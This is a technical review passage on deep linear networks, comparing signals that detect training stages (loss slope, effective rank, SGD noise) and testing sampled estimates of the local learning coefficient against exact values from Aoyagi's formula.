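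The low point comes roughly when the first mode reaches s₁ − s₂, the gap between the two largest singular values. With the singular values chosen here, that gap is half of s₁, so the low point at 1.34 nearly matches the time when the first mode is half learned, 1.32. Other singular values would not generally give this match.

*Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) reports the same dip and recovery in the weight matrices of nonlinear transformers. Its remedy is a "marginalized" effective rank, calculated without the singular value of the mode that presumably converged first. For the three-mode run, leaving out the strongest mode gives a second curve that dips to about 1.08 near time 2.48, when the second mode is half learned. The method can't show the third mode, because leaving out the second mode as well would leave a single singular value, which always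 has an effective rank of 1.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports the closest published check of effective rank against a solved linear network. The experiment trained a three-layer linear network with singular values 0.9 and 0.8 to convergence, then slowly reduced the regularisation strength, the weight of a penalty added to the loss. The test error dropped sharply at strengths of 0.42 and 0.36, close to the theoretical values, and the effective rank rose by one each time. This supports using effective rank to count the modes in a converged network. It gives no information about timing, because the transitions occurred as the penalty changed rather than during a single training run.

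### The noise in stochastic gradient descent

Most real training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. Corlouer and colleagues worked out how much of this noise acts on each mode and proposed this amount as a signal of learning.

They assumed white Gaussian inputs, fresh examples at every step, and balanced and aligned weights, and they replaced the separate steps of SGD with a continuous random process. Each mode then evolves independently. For a network with L weight matrices, step size η and batch size b, Corlouer and colleagues obtained

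dw = [L · w^(2(L−1)/L) · (s − w) + correction] dt + √D dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. The first term in the brackets is the growth rate under gradient flow, and the correction is proportional to η/b. The strength of the noise along the mode is

D = (η/b) · L² · [2(s − w)² + σ²] · w^(4(L−1)/L).

Here σ² is the variance of any label noise, meaning random errors in the outputs that the network is trained to match. Without label noise, D is small at the start, because changing tiny weights barely changes their product. It is small again at the end, because the network no longer makes errors along that mode. In between it has a peak, at

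w = s · (2L − 2)/(3L − 2),

which is s/2 for two layers and 0.6s for four. Corlouer and colleagues conclude that the noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned it, and can therefore predict when it will.

Without label noise, D is exactly 2η/b times the square of the gradient-flow growth rate, so the noise peaks when the mode grows fastest. The peak can confirm that learning is under way, but it gives no warning before the rise begins. D follows the growth rate because a single example changes w by the average growth rate times x², where x is the component of the input along that mode. For Gaussian inputs, x² has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so the steps vary most when the average step is largest. The noise does peak "before the mode is fully learned", but so would any signal that peaked during the rise, because w approaches s only gradually.

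Still, the peak comes close to half-rise. In the two-layer example, it coincides with the half-rise times. In a four-layer network, it comes after half-rise by about 8% of the time the mode takes to go from 10% to 90% learned. That mode's loss now falls fastest when its strength is 3s/7, which comes before half-rise by about 6% of the same interval.

Label noise weakens the signal. It keeps disturbing the weights after the network has learned the mode, so D no longer returns to zero. In a two-layer network, the peak moves from s/2 towards 3s/4 as the label noise increases, and it vanishes when

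σ² > s²/4.

For four layers the limit is lower, at 2s²/15. In the three-mode run the limits are 4, 1 and 0.25, so label noise with a variance of 0.5 would remove the peak of the weakest mode and leave the other two. A detector that picks the highest value of D over the whole run would fail at a lower noise level. With two layers, the noise at the end of training exceeds the earlier peak once σ² is above about 0.18s².

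For the main test, Corlouer and colleagues trained a four-layer network of 12 × 12 matrices on a target with singular values 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. The initial weights were small independent Gaussian numbers, so they were neither exactly balanced nor exactly aligned. During training, the researchers computed the covariance of the gradient noise across all the weights, extracted the part that acts on each mode, and compared it with the formula for D.

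The network learned the modes in order of size, and the noise along each mode peaked as that mode grew, roughly where the formula predicted. The SGD peaks were more abrupt than those in a simulation of the continuous process, and SGD took longer to learn the modes. Peak height was proportional to the step size and to 1/b, as predicted, and the pattern held when the hidden layers were twice as wide. Most interactions between modes were negligible, though a few became noticeable while the network was learning a mode.

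This is good evidence that the formula describes the noise even when its assumptions hold only approximately, but weaker evidence that the noise peak is a useful detector. Corlouer and colleagues show the comparison only in plots, without reporting timing errors, and did not compare the noise peak with a simpler signal such as the slope of the loss. Their measurement also uses the singular vectors of the target, which an experimenter would not have for a language model.

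### Trajectories and change-point methods

No published work appears to test trajectory principal components or change-point algorithms on a deep linear network, although researchers have used both on less tractable models.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in data. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) applies it jointly to the outputs of many transformers over training, so that each run becomes a curve in a shared space with few dimensions. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) applies a related analysis to the most recent weight updates, typically the last 10 to 30. Xu locates the gap where the ratio between neighbouring singular values is largest, and associates transitions with that gap opening or closing. Xu reports that changes in the gap preceded every grokking event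 observed, across model families with between 150,000 and 124 million parameters.

Change-point methods look for moments when the statistical behaviour of a series changes. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and Saphra, 2023) fits a hidden Markov model to measurements such as the norm and variance of the weights. The model divides the series into a small number of recurring states. The paper applies this method to grokking tasks, image classification and masked language modelling.

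*How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* explains that modular addition is a popular test case because the change from memorising to generalising is so dramatic that a method which misses it will probably miss subtler changes too. This is a reasonable first check, but modular addition has one obvious transition with no exact time, so a method could detect it and still place the stage boundaries badly.

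The linear solution could provide a harder test. In the aligned three-mode run, the weights move along only three fixed, perpendicular directions, one for each mode. They move fastest along the first direction until about time 1.65, then along the second until about 3.10, and then along the third. A detector that marks changes in the direction of fastest movement should report two boundaries, at those times. Each boundary comes well before the next mode is half learned.

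Such a test would also need runs without stages, such as random walks. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that a long random walk in many dimensions has most of its variance in the first few principal components. Plotted against each other, those components trace Lissajous curves, the smooth loops formed by combining two perpendicular oscillations. A bend in a PCA plot is therefore not enough to establish a stage boundary, since a random walk can produce one too.

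### How to score a detector

A timing error should be judged against how long the mode takes to learn. In this example, an error of 0.3 is more than half the length of the strongest mode's rise, but only about a seventh of the weakest mode's. The table therefore gives a scaled error in brackets after each firing time. This is the firing time minus the half-rise time, divided by the time the mode takes to go from 10% to 90% learned. A negative value means the detector fired early.

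| Detector | s = 4 | s = 2 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepest fall in loss, or peak gradient norm | 1.24 (−0.16) | 2.30 (−0.16) | 4.26 (−0.16) |
| Steepest fall in log loss | 1.32 (−0.01) | 2.48 (+0.01) | never |
| Numerical rank, threshold 0.1 | 0.87 (−0.83) | 1.74 (−0.67) | 3.51 (−0.50) |
| Effective rank rising past 1.5 and 2.5 | never | 2.27 (−0.19) | 5.18 (+0.26) |
| Peak SGD noise along the mode | 1.32 (0) | 2.48 (0) | 4.61 (0) |

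The loss-slope detector's error is the same fraction of the rise for every mode, because both its offset and the length of the rise are proportional to 1/s. This error depends on the choice of reference point, and a tester can remove it by using w = s/3. The errors of the two rank detectors vary from mode to mode, so no single correction would fix them.

The average timing error also does not show which boundaries the detector missed or falsely reported. One workable rule matches each true boundary with at most one detected boundary, which must fall between the times when the corresponding mode is 10% and 90% learned. Unmatched true boundaries count as missed, and unmatched detected boundaries count as extra. Under this rule, the numerical-rank detector misses the first two modes and produces two extra boundaries, even though it reports the correct number of boundaries in the correct order.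 When the rises of two modes overlap almost completely, it is fairer to treat them as one boundary.

A detector can also place a boundary inside a rise by chance. The three rises last 3.85 time units in total, so in a run of 8 units, a boundary placed at random has a 48% chance of falling inside one of them. Smaller initial weights make the test more demanding, because starting from w₀ = 10⁻¹² stretches the run to about 17 units without lengthening the rises, which lowers the chance to about 22%. The checkpoints also have to be close together. With a step size of 0.001, the gap between the steepest loss and half-rise is only 87 steps for the strongest mode, so checkpoints saved every 100 steps could not reliably show it.

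Finally, the test needs runs without a transition. Removing the hidden layer is an easy way to produce one. With a single weight matrix that starts at zero, every mode follows w = s(1 − e^(−t)), so the network learns all of them at the same relative rate. The loss falls smoothly from 10.5 to zero, with no plateau, and the effective rank stays at 2.60. The numerical-rank detector would still report three boundaries, at times 0.03, 0.05 and 0.11.

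Kakati scored monitoring signals in a similar way, setting the alarm thresholds on separate control runs. The combinations of signal and method that gave a timely alarm in 9 of 26 declines also raised alarms in two to seven of the 13 runs without a decline.

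## What learning coefficients are known exactly for deep linear networks?

Every signal in the previous section follows from the mode strengths and how the layers share them. The LLC needs a separate calculation because it depends on the shape of the loss surface around the current weights. Mathematicians have derived its exact value at the global minima of deep linear networks.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC by measuring volumes. Take a minimum w* of the loss, averaged over all possible data, and draw a ball around it in which the loss never falls below its value at w*. For a small tolerance ε, let V(ε) be the volume of the part of the ball where the loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

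V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

for some positive constant c. The exponent λ is the LLC at w*, and the whole number m is its *multiplicity*. When m is 1, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so it takes λ more bits to specify the low-loss region.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, so its low-loss region is a cross. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the cross has area 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/4. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the disc has an area of about 0.00000003 and the cross about 0.08.

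At an ordinary minimum with d weights, the loss rises quadratically in every direction. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. A degenerate minimum has flatter directions, which add less to λ. If the loss is a sum of separate terms, a direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4 instead of 1/2, and a direction in which it doesn't change adds nothing. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that λ is below d/2 whenever the minima form a curve or a surface. The minima of a deep linear network always do, because doubling one layer and halving the next leaves the product unchanged.

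The multiplicity m matters when flat directions cross. In the network with weights a and b and a target of 3, the minima form the smooth curve ab = 3. The loss rises only across the curve, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. If the target is 0, the loss is ½a²b² and the minima are the two axes. At the origin, where the axes cross, λ is still 1/2, but the volume has an extra factor of −log ε, so m = 2.

To calculate λ in general, mathematicians change coordinates until the loss is a product of even powers such as u₁^(2k₁)u₂^(2k₂). This change also multiplies the volume element by powers such as u₁^(h₁)u₂^(h₂). Each coordinate in the loss gives a candidate value (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates that share this value at one point. For the disc, polar coordinates turn the loss into r² and the area element into r dr dθ, which gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

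Such coordinates always exist for the losses considered here, but they are usually very hard to find. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any two-variable polynomial with rational coefficients. Deep linear networks are unusual in having a formula that works for millions of weights.

The learning coefficient, λ, comes from Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning, in which the penalty for a model's complexity grows as λ times the logarithm of the number of training examples. Classical statistics uses d/2 in place of λ, where d is the number of parameters. According to *Math for AI safety*, it is still an open question whether the same geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent finds. The exact coefficients can therefore be used to check measurements of the LLC, but not to predict when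 training will change stage.

### The formula

Aoyagi and Watanabe published the formula for the learning coefficient with two weight matrices in 2005, and Aoyagi extended it to any depth in 2024. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) restates the general version.

Suppose the input, hidden and output layers have n₀, n₁ and n₂ units, and the target matrix has rank r. The network must be able to represent the target, so r can't exceed the smallest of these widths. Subtract r from each width to get x = n₀ − r, y = n₁ − r and z = n₂ − r. If none of these three numbers is larger than the other two combined, then

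λ = ½r(n₀ + n₂ − r) + ⅛[(x + y + z)² − 2(x² + y² + z²) + e],

where e is 1 if x + y + z is odd and 0 if it is even. The multiplicity is m = 1 + e. If one of the three numbers is larger than the other two combined, the second term is half the product of the two smaller numbers, and m = 1.

For L weight matrices and layer widths n₀, …, n_L, subtract r from every width and sort the results from smallest to largest. Let ℓ be the largest number, up to L, for which the first ℓ + 1 results add up to at least ℓ times the last of them. The wider layers beyond these have no effect on the second part of the formula. Let S be the sum of the ℓ + 1 results and Q the sum of their squares. Let M be S/ℓ rounded up to a whole number, and let a = S − (M − 1)ℓ. Then

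λ = ½r(n₀ + n_L − r) + [S² + a(ℓ − a)]/(4ℓ) − Q/4,

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

These formulas are for networks without biases, the constants that a layer can add to its outputs. Aoyagi shows that biases increase λ by half the number of outputs and leave m unchanged.

The coefficient depends on the layer widths and the rank of the target, but not on the sizes of the target's nonzero singular values. The inputs also don't need to be white, as long as they vary in every direction. Correlations between inputs can then change the loss for a given error matrix by at most a constant factor up or down, which affects c but not λ or m. The exact coefficients therefore need fewer assumptions than the exact learning times.

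### Three layers of three units

The network from the three-mode run has three input, three hidden and three output units, with 18 weights in two matrices. For a target of rank 0, x, y and z are all 3, and the formula gives a learning coefficient of (81 − 54 + 1)/8 = 3.5. The coefficients for the other ranks are calculated the same way.

| Rank of target | First term | Second term | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
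| 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 1 |

An ordinary minimum with 18 weights would have λ = 9.

In *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024) gave a simpler reading of the formula by showing that λ is half the *codimension* of the set of minima. The codimension is the number of weights minus the dimension of the largest piece of that set, so we can check the table by counting dimensions.

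For the zero target, W₂ must map every output of W₁ to zero. The 3 × 3 matrices of rank k form a set of dimension k(6 − k), and for each such W₁, the allowed choices of W₂ form a space of dimension 3(3 − k). The total dimensions for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 9, 11, 11 and 9. The largest is 11, so λ = (18 − 11)/2 = 3.5.

For a target of rank 1, the largest piece has dimension 10, which gives λ = 4. In this piece both layers have rank 2.

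For a target of rank 3, W₁ can be any invertible matrix, and it determines W₂. The minima have dimension 9, so λ = 4.5. For a target of rank 2, the set of minima has two pieces, each of dimension 9, so λ is again 4.5. In one piece, W₁ is invertible and determines W₂, and the other is the same with the layers swapped. The pieces meet where both layers have rank 2, which makes m = 2.

In this example m equals the number of largest pieces, but Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi know of no simple relation between the two numbers in general.

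For most losses, half the codimension is only an upper bound on λ. The minima of w₁²w₂⁴, for example, have codimension 1, but λ is 1/4 instead of 1/2. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi therefore describe deep linear networks as "mildly singular". Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, warn that these networks don't show the full range of degeneracy other models can have. A method that measures λ correctly in deep linear networks could still fail at a more degenerate minimum.

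### Steps that leave the coefficient unchanged

Suppose a detector reported the exact λ for a target with as many modes as the network has learned so far. In the three-mode run, it would report 3.5 at first, 4 after the first mode, and 4.5 after the second. The value would stay at 4.5 after the third mode, so the detector would miss the last boundary.

The multiplicity m does change at the last step, from 2 to 1, but this has little effect on the volume. If we measured the slope of log V against log ε at a tolerance of ε = 10⁻⁶, the factor of −log ε would lower the slope by about 0.07 wherever m is 2. The slopes for ranks 0 to 3 would then be about 3.43, 4, 4.43 and 4.5. The slope would rise by only 0.07 at the last step, compared with 0.57 and 0.43 at the first two, and this last rise tends to zero as the tolerance shrinks.

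If all layers have the same width n, the formula gives λ = n²/2 for both rank n − 1 and rank n in any network with two or more weight matrices, so adding units or layers doesn't make λ distinguish these two ranks. With three weight matrices and three units per layer, the coefficients for ranks 0 to 3 are 3, 4, 4.5 and 4.5.

The width of the hidden layer does affect λ. The next table gives λ, with m in brackets, for a network with three inputs, three outputs and two weight matrices.

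| Hidden units | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 (1) | 3.5 (2) | 4 (1) | impossible |
| 3 | 3.5 (2) | 4 (1) | 4.5 (2) | 4.5 (1) |
| 4 | 4 (1) | 4.5 (2) | 4.5 (1) | 4.5 (1) |
| 5 | 4.5 (2) | 4.5 (1) | 4.5 (1) | 4.5 (1) |
| 6 or more | 4.5 (1) | 4.5 (1) | 4.5 (1) | 4.5 (1) |

With five or more hidden units, λ is the same for every target. A hidden layer this wide lets W₁ pass on all the information in the input, and W₂ must then satisfy nine equations to produce the correct 3 × 3 matrix, whatever its rank. The network can still learn its modes in clear stages, with a plateau in the loss before each one, but λ will not change from one stage to the next.

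Anyone testing an LLC-based detector on a deep linear network should therefore calculate the coefficients before choosing the widths. With two hidden units, every step changes λ, but the network can learn only two modes.

### Special and generic minima

The global minima for a single target don't all have the same LLC. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest of these LLCs, the *global* learning coefficient. It is the exponent for the total volume of low-loss weights, because the regions with the smallest exponent shrink most slowly as the loss threshold falls and eventually make up most of that volume.

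When the target is zero, equally good minima can have different LLCs. If both layers are zero, the LLC is 3.5. If W₁ is zero and W₂ is the identity matrix, the product is also zero, but any small change to W₁ shows up almost unchanged in the product. The loss therefore rises quadratically in nine directions, and the LLC is 4.5.

Hitchcock and Hoogland use this difference to generate two kinds of test points. At their *special* minima, each layer and every product of neighbouring layers has the same rank as the target. These are the most degenerate minima, and Aoyagi's formula applies to them directly. Their *generic* minima can be anywhere in the set, and each needs its own calculation.

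That calculation builds on the work of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, who classified the weights by the ranks of all these partial products. The LLC at a minimum is half the codimension of the largest piece of the set of minima that passes through it. A piece passes through the minimum if each of its typical ranks is at least as high as the corresponding rank at the minimum.

For the zero target in the 3-3-3 network, the ranks of W₁ and W₂ in the four pieces are (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0), and the codimensions are 9, 7, 7 and 9. All four pieces pass through the point where both layers are zero, so the LLC there is 7/2. Only the first passes through the point where W₁ is zero and W₂ is the identity, so the LLC there is 9/2.

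The global formula is proved, and the local rule is newer. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi wrote in 2024 that they expected the local rule to hold, and Hitchcock and Hoogland state it as a theorem for networks whose layers all have the same width. Applying it becomes computationally demanding as networks grow, because it requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems. Hitchcock and Hoogland used generic minima only in networks with up to about 10,000 weights, but used special minima in networks with up to about 100 million.

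A test has to compare each estimate with the learning coefficient for the kind of minimum where the estimate was made. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, estimated the LLC at randomly chosen global minima and compared the estimates with the global coefficient. They expected the two values to be close, but they did not know the exact LLC at each minimum, for which the global coefficient is only a lower bound.

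Training from balanced weights leads to special minima, because each balanced layer has the same rank as the product. Small random weights are only nearly balanced, so training may end at a generic minimum very close to a special one. The LLC is a limit as ε goes to zero, so the size of the leftover weights doesn't affect its exact value. With a zero target, W₁ = 0 and W₂ equal to 0.01 times the identity, the LLC is 4.5, the same as when W₂ is the identity itself. At tolerances too coarse to resolve such small weights, the volume shrinks with an exponent near 3.5, as it would around the point where both layers are zero.

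### What coefficient does a plateau have?

All these values are for global minima. But during training the network pauses near saddles, where the definition of the LLC doesn't apply, because it requires a ball in which the loss is never lower than at the centre. Every ball around a saddle contains points with lower loss.

The network with two weights, a and b, and a target of 3 has this problem at the origin. Its loss there is 4.5, and nearby the loss is lower wherever a and b have the same sign. The region where the loss is less than 4.5 + ε therefore always includes at least half of a small ball around the origin. Its volume doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, so the exponent is 0.

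We could instead measure the region where the loss is within ε of 4.5 in either direction. Near the origin, the loss differs from 4.5 by about 3ab, and the area of this region gives an exponent of 1. Or we could replace the target with the network's output at the origin, which is 0. The loss then becomes ½a²b² and the exponent is 1/2, so the three choices give different answers for the same point.

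Chen and colleagues use another shortcut to find the learning coefficient at critical points of the toy model of superposition. In mildly degenerate cases, they take half the number of directions perpendicular to the level set, the set of weights with the same loss. This works where the level set is smooth. At the origin of the two-weight network, the level set is a pair of crossing lines, so the number of perpendicular directions isn't defined.

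Furman and Lau tracked a linear network through a series of saddles, using the network's own current outputs as the target. The current weights are then always a global minimum of this substitute problem, so the LLC is defined throughout training. This is the usual justification for giving a plateau with k learned modes the coefficient of a rank-k target, though it relies on several assumptions.

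The first is that the substitute problem is the right one to study. Its LLC describes how many nearby weights compute nearly the same function, whereas the LLC for the original loss would describe how many do nearly as well on the task. At a saddle these differ, because some nearby weights do better. The substitute LLC contains no information about how far the network is from the real target or how soon it will leave the plateau.

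The weights must also be close to a special minimum of the substitute problem. This assumption is reasonable for a run that starts from small, nearly balanced weights, because the weights for the unlearned modes are still small in every layer. If one layer's weights for an unlearned mode were large and the next layer's were zero, the product would have the same rank but the LLC could be higher.

Finally, the sequence 3.5, 4, 4.5 appears in the three-mode run only if the measurement's tolerance is too coarse to detect the modes the network hasn't learned yet. The product of the weight matrices always has rank 3, so with the current outputs as the target, the exact LLC is 4.5 throughout training.

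At time 1.75, for example, the mode strengths are about 3.87, 0.10 and 0.003. Removing the second mode would raise the substitute loss by ½ × 0.10², or about 0.005, while removing the first would raise it by about 7.5. The measured coefficient will be near 4 only if the tolerance is well above 0.005 and well below 7.5.

Smaller initial weights widen this range. If every mode starts at 10⁻¹², the second mode has a strength of only about 0.0005 at time 5, when the first is fully learned. The lower limit is then about 10⁻⁷. The tolerance therefore acts much like the threshold in a numerical-rank detector. When the LLC is estimated by sampling, the sampler's settings determine the tolerance.

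## How well have estimators recovered the known learning coefficients?

Researchers have tested sampled LLC estimates against the exact values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights.

### From random steps to an estimate

The LLC describes how a volume shrinks, but nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. The standard estimator measures an average loss instead. It starts at the point of interest, w*, and works like this:

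1. Draw a random batch of training examples and compute the gradient g of the loss on that batch.
2. Change the weights by −(ε/2)[nβg + γ(w − w*)] + √ε·ξ, where ξ is a vector of fresh Gaussian random numbers with variance 1. The first term lowers the loss, the second pulls the weights back towards w*, and the third adds noise.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, discard the early steps (the *burn-in*), and average the loss over the rest.
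4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply the difference by nβ.

The first two steps are stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD. Here n is the number of training examples, and β is a constant called the inverse temperature, usually set to 1/ln n.

To see why this gives λ, ignore the pull for a moment and suppose the steps are small and numerous. The chain of sampled weights then visits each point with a frequency proportional to e^(−nβL), where L is the loss. Near the minimum, the volume with excess loss below x grows as x^λ. The chain therefore visits an excess loss of x with a frequency proportional to

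x^(λ−1) e^(−nβx).

This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ. If the multiplicity m is above 1, the result is too low by about (m − 1)/ln(nβ).

With a million training examples, nβ is about 72,000. At a minimum with λ = 4, the average excess loss is then 0.000055, and an error of 0.00001 in that average changes the estimate by 0.7. The average excess loss, λ/(nβ), is also the tolerance at which the estimator measures the loss surface, so the tolerance becomes finer with more data.

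The other settings can distort the estimate too. If the loss has curvature h in some direction, that direction should add ½ to λ. With the pull included, it adds

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ),

which is only ¼ when γ equals nβh. A strong pull therefore lowers the estimate, while a weak one may let the chain reach a different part of the loss surface.

Furman and Lau warn that if the step size ε is too small, the chain doesn't spread out fully and the estimate is too low, while if ε is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the run fail. They recommend tuning ε with a check from an older sampling method, which accepts or rejects each step according to its likely numerical error. SGLD accepts every step, but the experimenter can still calculate the probability that the older method would have accepted it, and adjust ε until the average is between 0.9 and 0.95. They also recommend running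 the chain until the loss is flat, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

Watanabe proved that an estimator of this form becomes unbiased as n grows, but his theorem assumes exact sampling within a bounded region. SGLD samples only approximately, and the pull doesn't confine the weights to a bounded region. The usual convergence theorems for SGLD don't apply either. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that these theorems assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, and that deep linear networks exceed it. With L weight matrices, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2L in the weights.

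Gradient descent can diverge on the loss w⁴. The slope at w = 10 is 4,000, so a step with a step size of 0.01 lands at −30. The next step lands at 1,050, and the one after that lands much farther from zero. SGLD can diverge in the same way if it strays too far from the minimum, so its accuracy on these networks has to be tested by experiment.

### Random minima in networks of every size

Furman and Lau first compared SGLD with a sampler that uses the full dataset at every step and corrects its own numerical errors. They ran both on a small nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 20 units, using between 100 and 100,000 training examples. The two methods gave nearly the same estimates, so the noise from SGLD's random batches had little effect in this case. SGLD was also much faster on large datasets. No formula gives λ for that network, so the agreement doesn't prove that either method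 was accurate.

The comparison with known values used random deep linear networks in six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million weights. Each weight was a Gaussian random number, and each weight matrix had a 50% chance of being reduced to a randomly chosen rank. Each network generated its own training data, so its weights were a global minimum. Each estimate took 10,000 or 50,000 SGLD steps, and only the last tenth counted towards the average.

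Furman and Lau tested 545 networks, 54 of them in the largest size class. In their plots, the estimates follow the theoretical values across the whole range of sizes. They also matched when ordinary training, rather than the experimenter, had found the minimum. But Furman and Lau report no average error. They chose the settings once for each size class, so these suited some networks better than others, and some chains diverged.

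A more basic problem is that the reference value is the global coefficient, and the LLC at a random minimum can be higher. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the 2025 version of the paper by Lau and colleagues uses the same reference.

The aggregate formula shows roughly how much error this could hide. For ten 100 × 100 weight matrices and a target of rank 50, the global coefficient is 4,437.5. But at a minimum where nine of the matrices are invertible and the other has rank 50, the LLC is 5,000. An estimator that returned 4,437.5 there would match the global coefficient exactly but be 11% too low. If it correctly returned 5,000, it would appear 13% too high. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SGLD estimates are roughly the right size over a very wide range of λ, but it can't establish whether they are accurate to within a few percent.

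### Five samplers and two kinds of minima

Hitchcock and Hoogland avoided this ambiguity by using the special and generic minima described earlier. They tested plain SGLD and four variants:

- *RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD* gives each weight its own step size, which is smaller where recent gradients have been large.
- *AdamSGLD* does the same, and also averages the gradient over recent steps.
- *SGHMC* gives the weights momentum, with a fixed amount of friction.
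- *SGNHT* also uses momentum, but adjusts the friction as it runs.

Individual step sizes help because curvature varies widely between directions. A step small enough to be stable in the steepest direction may be too small to explore a shallow one in the time available.

Each estimate used a million training examples, batches of 500 and a single chain of 50,000 steps, the first 90% of which were burn-in. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran every sampler at a range of step sizes. They recorded the relative error, (λ − estimate)/λ, and the share of runs that ended in numerical failure.

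In networks with about 100,000 weights or more, all tested at special minima, every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but many plain SGLD runs failed at those step sizes. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from one network to the next. Their advantage was less clear in the smallest of these networks and narrowed in the largest.

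Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version because its failures are easy to spot. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to orders of magnitude above d/2, the theoretical maximum for a network with d weights. AdamSGLD degrades gradually, and its loss record can look normal while the estimate is wrong. This matters in practice because the true LLC of a language model is not available to check an estimate against.

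The comparison between special and generic minima, made only in small networks, complicates the ranking. Plain SGLD was accurate at generic minima but too low at special ones. Larger steps didn't fix this and made more runs fail. The two adaptive samplers instead gave estimates that were systematically too high at generic minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. Across both kinds of minima, SGHMC and SGNHT appeared to do best.

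RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD is therefore the best-supported choice for special minima in large networks, but nobody knows whether it is also the best for generic minima in networks of that size.

In many applications only changes in the LLC matter, so Hitchcock and Hoogland also measured how often a sampler correctly ranked two networks by LLC. The adaptive samplers again did better over a wider range of step sizes in the larger networks. They began to rank networks correctly at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate estimates. An experimenter who only needs to know which of two networks has the higher LLC may therefore not need an unbiased estimate.

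### When the settings are fitted to the answer

Shirodkar and Narayanan tested the estimator on *reduced-rank regression*, which fits a linear map through a narrow hidden layer. This is a two-layer linear network under another name. Their networks had 10 inputs, 5 outputs and H hidden units, with H from 2 to 5, and the target had rank r. For these sizes the formula simplifies to

λ = (5H + 10r − Hr)/2.

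The 14 possible combinations of H and r give values from 9 to 25.

On average, the estimates reached 99% of the true value. The estimate was 8.98 for the smallest λ, 9, and 25.79 for the largest, 25. But Shirodkar and Narayanan used the known λ values to help choose the step size and the pull. This is only partly circular, because the same two settings had to work for 14 different values. The result shows that good settings exist, but an experimenter with an unsolved network wouldn't have known λ values to help find them.

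Individual estimates also varied widely, from 61% to 103% of the true λ. They put the 14 cases in only roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.717 (1 would mean a perfect match). Shirodkar and Narayanan attribute the misordering to tiny errors that swapped cases with nearly equal λ, but that can't be the whole explanation if at least one estimate was 39% too low.

A much stronger pull, chosen by how well the chains agreed with each other, raised the rank correlation to 0.978. But the product Hr, the width times the rank, has a rank correlation of 0.991 with λ and can be calculated without training a network. Shirodkar and Narayanan acknowledge that almost any quantity that grows with both H and r would do well here. They call the comparison a sanity gate, meaning that a measure should pass it but that passing proves little.

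Their second set of networks had three weight matrices, 20 inputs, 20 outputs and hidden layers of between 16 and 128 units. The target was missing between one and four of its 20 possible modes. The main text describes λ as constant once the hidden layers are wide enough to represent the target, but this is not quite right. For width 20 and two missing modes, the target has rank 18. Subtracting 18 from the four layer widths leaves 2, 2, 2 and 2, so in the notation of the previous section S = 8, Q = 16, ℓ = 3 and a = 2. The formula gives

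λ = ½ · 18 · 22 + (64 + 2)/12 − 16/4 = 198 + 5.5 − 4 = 199.5.

The paper's own appendix has the same value. Only from width 24 upwards is λ equal to 200 in every case.

| Missing modes | Exact λ, width 20 | Exact λ, widths 32 and 128 | Estimate, width 32 | Estimate, width 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 4.88 | 6.70 |
| 2 | 199.5 | 200 | 4.59 | 6.36 |
| 3 | 198.5 | 200 | 4.31 | 6.02 |
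| 4 | 197.5 | 200 | 4.02 | 5.68 |

The estimates are only 2% to 3% of the true value, so the small variation at width 20 hardly matters. Shirodkar and Narayanan attribute the gap to the difference between local and global coefficients, but the LLC at a global minimum cannot be below the global coefficient.

The pull is a more likely cause. A strong pull keeps the chain so close to its starting point that most directions add almost nothing to the average loss. When Shirodkar and Narayanan chose new settings for each network by looking for the steadiest chains, the estimates fell further, to between 0.014 and 0.081. They note that this criterion favours settings that hold the chain too tightly. Four tightly held chains will agree closely with each other, so their agreement does not rule out this error.

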